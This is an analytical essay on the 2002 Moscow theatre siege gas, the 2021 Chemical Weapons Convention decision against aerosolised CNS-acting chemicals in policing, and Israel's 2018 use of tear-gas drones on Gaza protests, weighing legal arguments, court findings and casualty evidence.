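Russian authorities produced several death tolls, partly because their methods differed and partly because hospitals and morgues did not record everything. The counts below are all in the court's judgment except the press figure, which comes from the Arms Control Association's *Russia Uses Opiate-Based Gas on Militants*.

| Whose count | Deaths | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
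| Press reports, October 2002 | 115–117 | Hostages killed by the gas |
| Moscow's health department, November 2002 | 120 | 114 dead on arrival at hospital and 6 who died there |
| Criminal investigators, end of 2002 | 129 | All hostage deaths, including 3 people who were shot |
| City prosecutors, October 2003 | 125 | Deaths resulting from the storming, without the 5 people the hostage-takers shot |
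| Russian government, to the court | 129 | 101 dead at the theatre, 21 beyond saving on arrival at hospital and 7 who died in hospital |

The prosecutors' two figures add up to 130, which is close to the total that most later writers use. The number of hostages is also uncertain. Prosecutors put it at 912, while the government told the court that rescuers had brought out 778 people, living and dead. The chemical therefore killed between one in seven and one in six of the hostages, depending on which figures are used. Neither fraction includes survivors with lasting harm, such as Eleonora Khudovekova, who lost her hearing.

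### What the chemical was

The first official statement after the storming did not mention gas. On 30 October, four days later, the health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, said that the substance was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and anaesthetic. According to the Arms Control Association, he also denied that the forces had used any chemical "that could fall within the international weapons convention".

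A year later the FSB described the gas only as a mixture based on fentanyl derivatives. It refused to give the formula even to the criminal investigators, citing national security.

The most specific evidence came from outside Russia. *Analysis of clothing and urine from Moscow theatre siege casualties reveals carfentanil* (2012) reports tests on the clothing of two British survivors and the urine of a third. The laboratory found carfentanil and remifentanil, two anaesthetics related to fentanyl, which fits what Shevchenko said. But the samples came from only three people, and Russia has never confirmed the result. The tests are therefore good evidence of what these survivors breathed, but weaker evidence that the mixture contained nothing else.

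The secrecy also affected the official account of why people died. Forensic experts working for Moscow's health department, who had not been told what the gas was, concluded that it had at most an "indirect effect". They blamed the deaths on a combination of stress, thirst, lack of oxygen, immobility and chronic illness. Prosecutors relied on this conclusion to deny that the gas had directly caused the deaths.

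Martin Furmanski, a toxicologist hired by a bereaved father, pointed out that nobody in the hall had died of a medical cause in three days, and that scores then died soon after the gas was released. He was also struck that three autopsy files all recorded the same two rare brain diseases. The judges similarly called it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died of earlier illnesses at almost the same time, and found that the gas was a primary cause of many of the deaths.

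### Whether sedation can be law enforcement

Shevchenko's denial is hard to defend because the Convention covers chemicals that temporarily incapacitate people, and the security forces used the gas for that purpose. The Convention's law-enforcement exemption gave Russia a better argument.

Even some opponents of these weapons accepted that argument. In *“Nonlethal” Chemical Weapons* (2003), an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, the microbiologist Mark Wheelis thought the use was legal because Russia was enforcing its own law on its own territory. He left open whether Russia's stock of the chemical had been legal, since outsiders did not know whether it had been made for policing or for war.

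Other experts read the exemption more narrowly. Abram Chayes and Matthew Meselson had argued in 1997 that any chemical used for law enforcement must have the properties of a riot control agent, and the treaty scholar Walter Krutzsch took the same position after the siege. On this reading, police may use tear gas but not anaesthetics. Both accounts made an exception for chemicals used in executions.

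The American law professor David Fidler (2005), in *The meaning of Moscow*, rejected this reading for four reasons:

1. If the exemption allows executions by lethal injection, it cannot be limited to riot control agents.
2. The exemption applies to "toxic chemicals", a term that the Convention defines separately and more broadly.
3. The Convention allows the most dangerous listed chemicals, those on Schedule 1, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, which rules out policing. It has no such restriction for Schedules 2 and 3. No chemical on any Schedule can be a riot control agent, so the drafters seem to have left room for police to use something else.
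4. Russia used a chemical that was not a riot control agent, and the other members acquiesced.

The arguments from the treaty's text are strong. The argument from state practice is much weaker, because governments can stay silent for many reasons, and Fidler concedes that one incident cannot settle what a treaty means.

The Convention's types-and-quantities condition still limits when police can sedate people, and Fidler read it together with human-rights law. On this reading, police who cannot control the dose each person inhales or the conditions of exposure may use the chemical only in an "extreme" situation, meaning an urgent threat to life that less dangerous methods have failed to end. The siege met that test. In any other situation, police would need physical custody of the person to control dose and exposure, and the ban on cruel or degrading treatment would then rule out nearly every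 use.

This is a sensible reading of a badly drafted clause, and it would have prevented the use of anaesthetics at demonstrations. But it lets the government that wants to use the chemical decide whether the situation is extreme. The 2021 decision on aerosols largely removed that discretion.

### Why no state complained

Any member of the Convention could have formally asked Russia to explain itself or requested an inspection, but none brought a complaint. The members held their first review conference about six months later, and according to Fidler they failed to address the issues the siege had raised.

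One reason for them not to complain was legal. Most experts thought the operation fell within the exemption, so a complaint would probably have failed, and a formal ruling in Russia's favour might have encouraged other states to buy similar chemicals.

Politics probably mattered too. The siege came a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and few governments would have wanted to side, even on a technical point, with people who had threatened to blow up a theatre audience. The US military had also been paying for research into incapacitants, much of it classified, and Wheelis complained that the stated reasons for this work were almost entirely military. This would have made it awkward for the United States to demand details of Russia's programme. No government publicly explained its silence, so these motives are inferred from the circumstances.

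### The judgment in Strasbourg

The survivors and relatives had more success with human-rights law. Sixty-four people applied to the European Court of Human Rights. In December 2011, seven judges ruled unanimously that Russia's decision to use the gas had not violated the right to life, but that its handling of the rescue and the investigation had.

The court normally requires lethal force to be "absolutely necessary", but it applied a looser standard to the storming because the authorities had little time and did not control the building. The judges accepted that there was a real and immediate risk of mass deaths, that most of the demands were unrealistic, and that the authorities had good reason to see an assault as the lesser evil.

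The relatives argued that the gas was an indiscriminate weapon because it affected hostages and hostage-takers alike. In an earlier case, the court had condemned Russia for bombing a village where fighters were hiding among civilians. The judges distinguished the gas from that bombing because, although dangerous and potentially lethal, it was not meant to kill and left the hostages "a high chance of survival". They also found that it had made an explosion less likely, and concluded that its use was not disproportionate.

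The European Court of Human Rights examined the rescue more strictly than the decision to use gas, because the authorities had had two days to plan the rescue and controlled the streets outside. The court accepted that the FSB might have feared a leak before the assault, but saw no reason for the FSB to keep the doctors uninformed afterwards, when about 90 minutes remained to send for the right medicines and give instructions. The late evacuation, poor coordination, missing equipment and haphazard transport added to the failure. The court found that Russia had violated its duty to protect the hostages' lives.

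The court found a further violation in the investigation, which had focused on the hostage-takers. Investigators had not questioned most of the officials who ran the operation, and those officials' working papers had been destroyed. The investigating team included FSB officers. The laboratory that examined the dead reported to the city health department, whose head had organised the medical response.

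The ruling on the gas depends heavily on the rescue. The judges said that the hostages' chance of survival "depended on the efficiency of the authorities' rescue effort", and then found that effort seriously inadequate. If a weapon is acceptable only when doctors are ready to treat everyone it affects, using it without telling the doctors looks like a bad decision about the weapon as well as the rescue. The court could separate the two because it thought the authorities still had time to correct the problems after the release. That is a fair point about the 90 minutes but a less convincing one about the planning, because the people who chose the gas knew all along that the hospitals were preparing for blast wounds.

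The judgment awarded the families modest compensation. Svetlana Gubareva, a former hostage who lost her partner and 13-year-old daughter, received €66,000.

### Rescuers and abusers

Defenders of the operation can point out that most of the hostages survived. FSB experts concluded that detonating all the explosives together would have killed or seriously injured most of the people in the hall. An assault with guns alone would have given the bombers more time to act. Chechen separatists had already seized a hospital in the southern Russian city of Budyonnovsk in 1995, and 166 people died. Two years after the theatre siege, more than 330 people, 186 of them children, died when militants seized a school in Beslan.

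The relatives disputed how much the gas had achieved. Some of the hostage-takers stayed awake long enough to shoot, but none set off a bomb, and the relatives took this as a sign that they had never meant to. They also said experts had put the chance that one blast would trigger the rest at between 3.7% and 14%. The judges called the claim about the hostage-takers' intentions speculation, and they were right to judge the decision by what officials could know at the time. But nobody can show that the gas prevented a massacre, because nobody knows whether the bombers would have carried out their threat.

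Wheelis granted that the rescue could count as a success, since more than 80% of the hostages survived, but he objected that the method would seldom work again. Hostage-takers who had heard about Moscow would come prepared, and the chemical would lose its value in the situation that was supposed to justify it. It would still work against people who had no protection and did not expect an attack, so Wheelis thought that dictators, criminals and terrorists would get more use out of incapacitants than democratic police forces would. Once police forces began buying them, repressive governments would get them through the ordinary trade in police equipment, and armies would be tempted to borrow the stocks.

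Wheelis also rejected the label "non-lethal". He expected an incapacitant to kill 10 to 20% of the people exposed to it, even on optimistic assumptions, while the chemical weapons of the First World War killed about 7% of their casualties. The comparison is a little unfair, because the wartime figure covers soldiers in the open, many of whom had gas masks, while the hostages were shut in a hall and had gone three days with little food or sleep. It still shows that an incapacitant can kill a larger share of its victims than a chemical weapon intended to kill.

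In 2007 one of the applicants commissioned an expert report from Wheelis, who wrote that the authorities should have expected significant numbers of deaths. People who collapse suddenly in their seats can suffocate even if the drug itself is safe. Wheelis declined to say whether using the drug had been unwise in the circumstances. This makes sense because his case against incapacitants is about what happens when states develop and sell them. One can believe the Russian commanders had no better option on 26 October and still think the world would be safer if no police force stocked such chemicals.

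The argument about abuse is a forecast, so it is harder to test than the death toll. It is persuasive mainly because abuse requires less than rescue does. A rescuer needs an unprepared opponent, a closed building and hundreds of medical staff standing by, while a government that wants to arrest a crowd and does not much care who dies needs only the chemical.

### From hostages to crowds

The siege is poor evidence for using sedatives on demonstrators. The hostages might have died if nobody had intervened, so they stood to gain from the risk that the security forces imposed on them. Protesters are usually in no such danger, so even a much lower death rate would leave them worse off.

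Sedation also does not disperse a crowd, because people who have collapsed cannot leave. Wheelis saw that sedation would appeal to a repressive state, which could immobilise protesters and take them into custody.

The medical demands would be enormous. The relatives told the European Court of Human Rights that Peru had considered using a fentanyl-based gas during a hostage crisis in 1997 and had asked American officials for advice. The Americans reportedly advised against it because 400 hostages would have needed 1,000 doctors, and Peru gave up the idea. In Moscow, the authorities had a capital city's hospitals and two days' warning but still failed to look after fewer than a thousand people, and a large demonstration can be many times that size.

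A police force that wanted to sedate a crowd could not easily rely on the judgment either. The judges excused Russia's vague rules on the gas because the crisis was "totally unpredictable, exceptional" and needed its own response. They contrasted it with more or less routine police operations, in which lax rules on lethal weapons can by themselves violate the right to life.

The death rate in Moscow cannot be used to predict what would happen elsewhere, because the hostages were exhausted, the hall was closed and help came late. A prompt rescue would probably have saved some of those who died. Supporters of incapacitants could reasonably argue that a safer drug and well-briefed doctors would lead to fewer deaths. But the Russian government told the court that it could not have allowed for the differences between fit young gunmen and weakened hostages, some of them very old or very young,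 and that some deaths were unavoidable. The same problem would arise in any crowd of mixed age and health.

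## The 2021 decision on incapacitating chemicals in policing

On 1 December 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that its law-enforcement exemption does not allow police to release chemicals that act on the central nervous system as aerosols. For most governments, this settled the legal question raised by the 2002 Moscow siege. Russia, China and Iran voted against the decision and maintain that it has no legal effect.

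### From a Swiss paper to a roll call

The ICRC told the Convention's first review conference in 2003 that it was alarmed by police and military interest in incapacitants. By 2018 it wanted riot control agents to be the only toxic chemicals police could use as weapons, according to a statement quoted by Dando (2020). Switzerland was the first government to raise the matter formally, in a paper for the second review conference in 2008, and Australia became a leading advocate in 2014. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (Walker-Nederkoorn, 2021) recounted this history to the Conference of the States Parties the day before the vote.

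Supporters circulated joint papers calling for discussion for several years. Twenty-three states backed the 2015 paper, and 39 backed the version that went to the OPCW in March 2017. In October 2019 the United States, Australia, Switzerland and 19 co-sponsors asked for a formal decision instead. Under their plan, the Executive Council would recommend an "understanding" of the Convention, and the full Conference would then adopt it.

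The Council took almost a year and a half to decide. China, Iran and Syria submitted a paper against the draft in October 2020, and Russia wanted members to agree on definitions first. On 11 March 2021 the Council recommended the understanding by a qualified majority, and the Conference later adopted its wording almost unchanged. The draft had 32 sponsors when the Council voted and 52 by December, according to the OPCW (2021).

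The sponsors still could not get consensus, so Switzerland requested a roll-call vote. Quinn explains in *OPCW*, a summary of the session, that such a request starts a 24-hour delay for consultations. A decision then needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

The sponsors won easily under that rule, with 85 of the 95 votes cast for or against. The full roll call in the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa among the abstainers. If abstentions had counted toward the total, the sponsors would have fallen one vote short. An abstention is poor evidence that a government wants these weapons. Quinn reports that several states abstained in all four of the session's roll calls because they objected to deciding anything without consensus. Syria joined the opponents' joint statement but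 could not vote because members had suspended its rights that April.

### Aerosols only

In the decision, members declared that releasing CNS-acting chemicals as aerosols is "understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". A police force that keeps a sedative to spray on people can therefore no longer cite law enforcement as its permitted purpose, so the sedative is a chemical weapon, whether an officer or a drone releases it.

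The sentence mentions only use, but it implies a ban on development and stockpiling, since Article I forbids states to make or keep chemical weapons. In *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, Crowley and Dando (2024) want governments to state this ban explicitly in national policy, end any work on such weapons and destroy existing stocks. However, the inference depends on the owner's intent, so an interior ministry could keep the same drug and say that it was meant for darts.

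The decision covers only aerosols, so it leaves out darts and every other way of delivering a drug. According to Crowley and Dando, the OPCW's scientific advisers have noted that it does not cover gases either. It also leaves out toxic chemicals that disable people by acting on parts of the body other than the central nervous system. Quinn (2022) reported in *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* that the ICRC and Bradford University asked for a broader ban covering other chemicals and other forms of delivery. The omission of gases is the hardest to justify, because a gas reaches everyone in a room, as an aerosol does, while a dart affects one chosen person.

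One paragraph of the decision confirms that munitions and devices "specifically designed" to release these chemicals are chemical weapons. Crowley and Dando also worry that this wording might not cover general-purpose equipment. This seems too pessimistic, because the decision's key sentence covers aerosolised use by any means, and under the Convention a banned chemical is a weapon even without a device to deliver it.

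Police may still use tear gas. Members could have adopted the ICRC's simpler rule, that riot control agents are the only toxic chemicals police may use as weapons. Germany and Switzerland told the OPCW in 2013 that their own laws already contained this limit. Members instead excluded only one class of chemical, and only in aerosol form, so a government can still argue that the exemption covers a chemical that is neither tear gas nor an aerosolised sedative.

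The decision also added no declarations or inspections. A member that suspects another of keeping such a weapon has to rely on the Convention's older procedures, such as formal questions. In October 2021, 45 countries used that procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. According to Quinn's summary, they found Russia's answers unsatisfactory, and Russia was equally unhappy with the replies to its own questions.

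### The case against the decision

The fullest statement of the opposing case is the Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021), submitted days before the Council voted. Russia's main complaint was that nobody could tell what the draft would ban, because it contained no list of chemicals and no test for identifying them. Russia argued that because nerves connect the brain to every organ, any chemical that affects the body also involves the central nervous system.

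Russia expected several problems to follow from this vagueness:

- The term might cover hundreds of thousands of compounds used in medicine, farming and industry, including drugs that patients inhale.
- States could accuse each other of violations, and impose sanctions, on the basis of a term that each defined for itself.
- Police usually release the tear gas CS as an aerosol too, so a loose reading could restrict ordinary riot control.
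- Many of the drugs already fall under United Nations drug-control treaties, which have their own lists and monitoring bodies.

Russia also defended the use of incapacitating chemicals in policing. The Convention does not define law enforcement, and Russia considered the methods of law enforcement a sovereign matter for each state. It argued that in a terrorist attack, only an inhaled chemical can stop people quickly and reversibly. It accused Western countries of studying sedatives as "non-lethal" weapons, and noted that the OPCW's scientific advisers had never recommended a ban. The advisers had found that only 17 of the 59 chemicals that states had declared as riot control agents met the Convention's definition. Russia wanted members to correct that list first, then define the terms, list the banned chemicals, coordinate with the drug-control bodies and finally amend the Convention.

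Iran (2021) argued that a chemical should remain lawful if it can meet the types-and-quantities condition, the Convention's existing test for police chemicals. The sponsors wanted to exclude a whole class of chemicals because some of them are dangerous. Iran denied that all CNS-acting chemicals have a low safety margin, and the OPCW's advisers had written only that they "can have" one. Iran added that the aerosol form was no reason to exclude them, since tear gas comes in the same form.

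The sponsors answered the concern about medicine well. Members stated in the decision that it does not address other permitted purposes, and Walker-Nederkoorn assured the Conference that it would not restrict research, medical or pharmaceutical uses. An inhaled migraine drug remains lawful because its purpose is medical. The concern about tear gas is also weak, because the OPCW text distinguishes irritants from chemicals that act "primarily on the central nervous system".

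The sponsors were less convincing about definitions. They could fairly say that the Convention's bans have never depended on a list, and that a closed list would miss any drug invented later, but they could have given examples. Crowley and Dando, who strongly support the decision, also complain that nobody has defined "CNS-acting chemicals" and want the OPCW to publish an indicative list. An indicative list would have answered much of Russia's objection without limiting the ban to the chemicals on it.

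Iran's point is fair in principle, since a drug with a wide safety margin would be less dangerous than the Moscow gas. But the British Medical Association concluded in 2007 that no drug could incapacitate people in a tactical situation without a risk of death, and that none was likely in the foreseeable future. Under the decision, the scientific advisers are to keep reviewing the evidence, so members could reconsider if the evidence changed.

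Two days after the vote, Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that there were about 10,000 such substances and that the decision would have no "political and practical" consequences. In March, Russia had written of hundreds of thousands of compounds and warned that states would have to change their laws on police equipment. The difference between the two numbers supports Russia's complaint about definitions, but Shulgin's prediction undercuts its warning about new obligations.

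### An understanding or an amendment

An amendment changes the text of a treaty, while an understanding records how the members read the existing text. The difference mattered because Article XV of the Convention makes amendments hard to pass. A majority of all members must vote in favour at a special conference, no member may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. Russia's plan ended with an amendment, so Russia could have vetoed the result.

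Russia argued that an understanding must follow from the treaty's existing rules and that all parties must agree to it. China, Iran, Russia and Syria said in a joint statement that the Conference had acted "ultra vires", or beyond its legal powers, and that the decision "could not have any legal effect(s)" on members' rights and duties.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take account of later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice held that resolutions adopted without Japan's support did not count as such an agreement. A vote of 85 states therefore cannot, by itself, settle the Chemical Weapons Convention's meaning for the ten that voted against.

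But this does not free Russia to spray sedatives. If the law-enforcement exemption never covered that use, the Convention prohibited Russia from it before the vote and still does. The sponsors took this position. Walker-Nederkoorn told the Conference that the decision "does not create new legal obligations", and South Korea's delegate said much the same. On the day of the vote, the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) nevertheless publicly stated that members had voted for such use to "be forbidden in national law enforcement". The two statements are consistent only if the Convention already forbade such use.

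The understanding can safely be called strong evidence of what the Convention means, since the body that oversees the treaty adopted it. Crowley and Dando went further in 2025 and called the understanding itself binding on all members, which is a less certain claim. Governments that supported the understanding will find it hard to defend such weapons later, and those that opposed it can expect other members to treat any use as a violation.

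The decision weakens the sponsors' argument by basing members' understanding on "the current state of scientific and technological progress". This is reasonable, since their objection concerns safety, but a state with a new drug could argue that the understanding no longer applies.

### Alleged programmes

The United States campaigned for the decision partly in response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals "for offensive purposes", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022).

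The State Department "certifies" that Russia and Iran are violating the Convention, but for reasons unrelated to incapacitants, such as Russia's use of nerve agents in assassination attempts and Iran's failure to declare chemical weapons it sent to Libya in the 1980s. On incapacitants, it says only that it "has concerns" about both countries. It "cannot certify" that China complies, because of concerns about research into toxins and pharmaceutical-based agents, the American term for drugs adapted as weapons. Classified versions of the report contain more detail, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the full evidence is.

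The public evidence is most detailed for Iran. According to the State Department, military-controlled universities there have studied sedating chemicals since 2005, and some of their published papers mentioned using them as weapons, including one that referred to the Moscow siege. In 2014 a chemistry department at one of these universities tried to buy far more of a veterinary sedative than its stated research required. In December 2020 the United States sanctioned an Iranian defence company, Shahid Meisami Group, and its director over projects to test and produce incapacitants.

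For Russia, the State Department cites the siege and a 2018 paper in which Russia argued that the Convention did not regulate such use. For China, it cites research at military institutes and scientists' stated interest in military uses. The evidence on China is weaker because the Convention allows research into protection against chemical weapons, which can involve the same chemicals, and signing a joint statement against the decision does not show that a country has a programme. The United States is also a rival of all three governments, which may bias its assessment, though anyone can check the published papers.

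In a 2015 article, independent researchers Crowley and Dando wrote that public information "clearly indicates" that China, Israel and Russia had acquired or developed incapacitant weapons. They added that police or security services in those countries had possessed or used them since 1997. The purpose of research in other countries was often unclear, so they were less sure about it. Israel has signed the Convention but never ratified it, so the 2021 decision does not bind Israel under any interpretation.

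### Follow-up and money

Members made no one specifically responsible for carrying out the decision. They asked the scientific advisers to monitor the science and report at least to each review conference. The advisers' report for the 2023 conference recommended a temporary working group on CNS-acting chemicals. In November 2024 Crowley and Dando complained that there was no dedicated process to help states apply the decision. A year later they were still asking for the working group, a definition and the list of examples.

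These steps would be modest, and a majority large enough to pass the decision could probably approve them too. But by late 2026, the OPCW was short of money for work it had already promised. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) warned in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

On 23 November the OPCW's new director-general, the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was in a "precarious situation". *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full 2026 contribution. Dallafior had told staff that operations would pause in December, and the OPCW may have to interrupt the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境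 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state media report, put the shortfall at about €20 million and said the pause would begin on 1 December, while the organisation reviewed its plans for 2027.

The OPCW's authority also depended on whether governments cooperated. It could still work effectively with willing ones, such as Syria's new leaders. Koblentz credits them with important progress in clearing up the chemical weapons left by Bashar al-Assad, whom rebels overthrew in December 2024. The OPCW has much less power over governments that reject its decisions, and the three countries whose work on incapacitants most worried Washington all voted against this one. The United States led the campaign for the decision and in 2021 was urging other members to pay their arrears, but five years later its own arrears were the main reason the OPCW had so little money to follow the decision up.

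## Israel's tear-gas drones over Gaza and the industry behind them

Israeli police began dropping tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters in Gaza in March 2018. Companies had advertised drones for this purpose for several years, but there was little public evidence that police had used them on crowds. The Gaza protests lasted for months, and reporters, doctors and United Nations investigators documented them. Their records are the best early evidence on whether dropping gas from the air spares people more harmful force.

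### What was on sale in 2015

Three years earlier, *Tear Gassing by Remote Control* (Crowley, 2015) had surveyed remotely operated equipment that releases tear gas or pepper spray. Crowley worked with the Omega Research Foundation, whose researchers photographed stands at arms and police fairs and kept the brochures. The survey also drew on company websites (some deleted and recovered from web archives), press reports and government documents. Before publication, the researchers tried to contact the makers and the governments that oversee them, and Crowley printed the replies.

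The products fell into six groups:

- fixed indoor dispensers, for prisons and guarded buildings
- outdoor devices that clear an area or keep people out of it
- automatic grenade launchers
- launchers with many barrels
- ground robots
- drones

Crowley called all of this equipment "remote control", but some of it needed no operator. A German company had developed an alarm that warned an intruder and then released tear gas if they kept coming. A Chinese state factory advertised tear-gas "mines" that went off when disturbed. Like the motion-sensor sprinkler, these weapons are autonomous, although they are closer to burglar alarms than to robots.

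Commercial secrecy limited the search, and Crowley warned that the companies in it were not a representative sample, so the survey can show that a kind of product existed but not how common it was. A company's brochure shows what it hoped to sell and what it thought police wanted to hear, but not that the product worked, that anyone bought it or that police used it on people. Crowley found no documented case of widespread police use. Some of the older evidence of purchases came from American prisons. In 1990, newspapers reported that a jail in Camden, New Jersey, was installing a system to gas prisoners by remote control.

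Marketing material can be hard to interpret, as the case of the Austrian company Schiebel shows. In 1997 the US Army tested whether an early version of Schiebel's helicopter drone could deliver non-lethal munitions, using smoke grenades in place of tear gas. Schiebel told Crowley in 2015 that it had built the current model only for reconnaissance and had never promoted it for riot control. But a 2010 interview with its chairman had listed riot control agents among the drone's military applications, and an Indonesian firm was still advertising that use. Schiebel replied that it had had no contact with the firm for at least five years. Schiebel most likely explored the idea and later dropped it, and the record contains no evidence that its aircraft were ever used to gas a crowd.

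A South African company, Desert Wolf, made much bolder claims about its Skunk, a drone advertised for firing pepper balls at crowds. It announced an order for 25 from an international mining company in 2014, and by October 2015 it said it was filling orders for about 400 from seven customers. These figures came from the seller, so they deserve some suspicion. The International Trade Union Confederation feared the drone would be used on workers and called it "deeply disturbing and repugnant". The South African government told Crowley that it could not regulate the exports, because Desert Wolf sold the drone without the barrels or the pepper balls and the aircraft itself fell below the thresholds for missile-technology controls. A company can thus export a riot-control drone as an ordinary aircraft and leave the customer to arm it.

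Demand for riot-control equipment was growing. The Arab uprisings of 2011 and the mass protests that followed on other continents led to orders for millions of tear-gas canisters. The media scholar Anna Feigenbaum, who did fieldwork at Milipol, a Paris security fair, in 2013 and 2015, argues that the industry profits from political upheaval.

At the 2015 fair, the Israeli company ISPRA displayed a riot-control system for drones. In its leaflet, the company promised "maximum accuracy" and "minimum injuries to civilians", and said the system would keep police at a distance from rioters. *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, a case study by the civil-liberties groups of INCLO and the doctors of Physicians for Human Rights, reports that Israeli security forces later bought gas capsules for their drones from ISPRA. The capsules were not necessarily for the system displayed at the fair.

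### The first flights

The Lebanese channel al-Mayadeen broadcast footage of a drone dropping gas on a protest at the Gaza boundary on 9 March 2018. According to DroneDJ's *Israel is using drones to drop tear gas on Gaza protesters* (2018), an army spokesperson said the Border Police, a branch of Israel's national police, had flown the drone. The Border Police declined to comment.

Less than two weeks later the police were promoting the drone. Their deputy commissioner, Yaakov Shabtai, told Israeli television that it "neutralizes any danger to the troops" and could reach places the police previously could not. The police considered the earlier flight a successful test and planned to use the drones at larger marches expected in the coming weeks. Daily Alert, which summarised these remarks from the Israeli press, also noted that the army was building sand berms for snipers along the boundary,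 so Israel was preparing to use both gas from the air and rifle fire at the same protests.

The marches began on 30 March. Tens of thousands of Palestinians gathered near the fence to demand an end to Israel's blockade of Gaza and the right to return to land their families had fled in 1948. Police spokesman Micky Rosenfeld said the drone released gas over areas that police wanted to stop protesters from reaching, according to an AFP report carried by Channels TV.

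The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the independent international Commission of inquiry* (2019) later gave a more practical explanation for the use of drones. The sea breeze tended to blow tear gas back towards the Israeli side, and gas fired from the berms did not travel far enough. Soldiers would have exposed themselves by moving closer to the fence, whereas drones could release the gas deeper inside Gaza. Israeli forces used them throughout the protests.

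Israel regarded the marches as a security threat rather than ordinary demonstrations. It argued that Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, was using the crowds as cover for attacks, and that a mass breach of the fence could endanger soldiers and nearby villages. The investigators found that the demonstrations were civilian but at times violent. Protesters threw stones, cut through the fence and launched burning kites and balloons into Israel. Because Israel refused to cooperate, the investigators had to take its position from public statements and court filings.

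This disagreement affects whether the gas was legal, because the ban on tear gas applies only in warfare. Israel never ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the ICRC considers the ban binding on all states under customary international law. Israel maintained that its use of force against unarmed civilians at the protests met law-enforcement standards. If those standards applied, tear gas was lawful in principle, but each use had to be necessary and proportionate.

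For comparison, Israeli police rules for riots elsewhere require a warning before police use tear gas and similar means, and precautions that allow for children and elderly people in the crowd. They also prohibit tear gas indoors or in densely populated areas. In *Stop Turning a Blind Eye to Tear Gas Misuse*, Crowley (2018) complained that no member of the Convention had publicly raised at the OPCW a case of police misusing tear gas. This left outside scrutiny mostly to journalists and human-rights investigators.

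### Which injuries came from drones

Calcalist's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters* reports that on the first day of the marches, an AFP correspondent saw a drone drop about ten tear-gas canisters and said the falling canisters injured a number of people.

The best-documented incident was on 13 April 2018 in Khan Younis, in southern Gaza, where a drone dropped canisters on a field hospital clearly marked with medical insignia. A doctor there told the UN investigators that canisters came through the roof of the tent and that the gas affected everyone inside, about 40 medical workers and ten patients. The staff had to abandon the tent and treat themselves outside. Another witness described several drones arriving one after another and health workers fainting. The investigators also had video of the incident.

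INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights cite a similar case, in which a foreign correspondent saw a drone release gas over a communal tent about 500 metres inside Gaza. The women and children in the tent were not taking part in the protest.

The total number of injuries drones caused is much harder to establish. The UN investigators' casualty table, which The Wire reproduced, lists 1,084 people hit directly by tear-gas canisters between 30 March and 31 December 2018, including 233 children and 85 health workers. But Israeli forces also fired canisters from rifles and vehicle-mounted launchers, and the table does not separate these from canisters dropped by drones.

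The investigators also described three deaths from canister strikes, but did not attribute any of them to a drone. Jamal Afana, 15, died after a canister hit the back of his head near Rafah in May. A witness said that vehicles, drones and rifles were all releasing gas at the time. Ahmad Al Assi, 22, died in June after a similar blow. In October a canister fractured the skull of Ahmad Abu Habl, 15, and lodged in his head, which suggests it was fired from a launcher rather than dropped from a small drone.

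It is also unclear how badly the gas itself harmed people. Several witnesses told the investigators that it was stronger than usual, and a humanitarian worker described convulsions and loss of control of the limbs. The investigators lacked the time and resources to examine these claims. The claims are a good reason for laboratory tests, but they are not evidence that Israel used a different chemical. People who breathe a lot of ordinary tear gas can also become very ill, and a frightened witness may not be able to tell the difference.

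Drones can therefore be linked with confidence to some injuries from falling canisters and to the gassing of the hospital. They probably caused more of the 1,084 canister injuries, but the number is unknown.

### Whether gas replaced bullets

Israeli forces used tear gas and live fire from the first day of the Gaza protests, although supporters of less-lethal weapons argue that a soldier who can use gas has less need to shoot. They killed 16 Palestinians and wounded 758 with live fire on 30 March, when the drones flew, according to Gaza health ministry figures in The Jakarta Post's *Clashes, 16 dead as thousands of Gazans march near Israel border* (2018).

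The second Friday was less bloody than the first, but Israeli troops killed at least seven people and wounded nearly 300 with live fire, according to DW's *Palestinians killed in Gaza border protests* (2018). DW's *Palestinians gather for mass protests at Israeli border* put the death toll at 34 by the third Friday. The deadliest day of the protests was 14 May. A captioned photograph in Bellingcat's *Israeli drone drops tear gas at Palestinian demonstrators* (2018) shows that drones were also used at a protest marking the 70th anniversary of the Nakba, the Palestinian name for the mass displacement of 1948.

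By the end of the year, Israeli forces had shot 183 people dead at the protests and wounded 6,106 with live ammunition. Bullet fragments, rubber-coated bullets or tear-gas canisters had injured another 3,098, according to UN News' *Gaza probe finds ‘reasonable grounds’ Israeli forces committed international human rights violations*. Live ammunition caused about two-thirds of the recorded injuries, although drones were available throughout the campaign.

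Without gas from the air, more people might have reached the fence and soldiers might have shot more of them. These figures cannot rule that out, because the police introduced the drones just before the marches began and there is no comparable series of protests without them. But live fire continued on a very large scale, so the claim that drones replaced it in Gaza rests entirely on a guess about how many more people soldiers would otherwise have shot.

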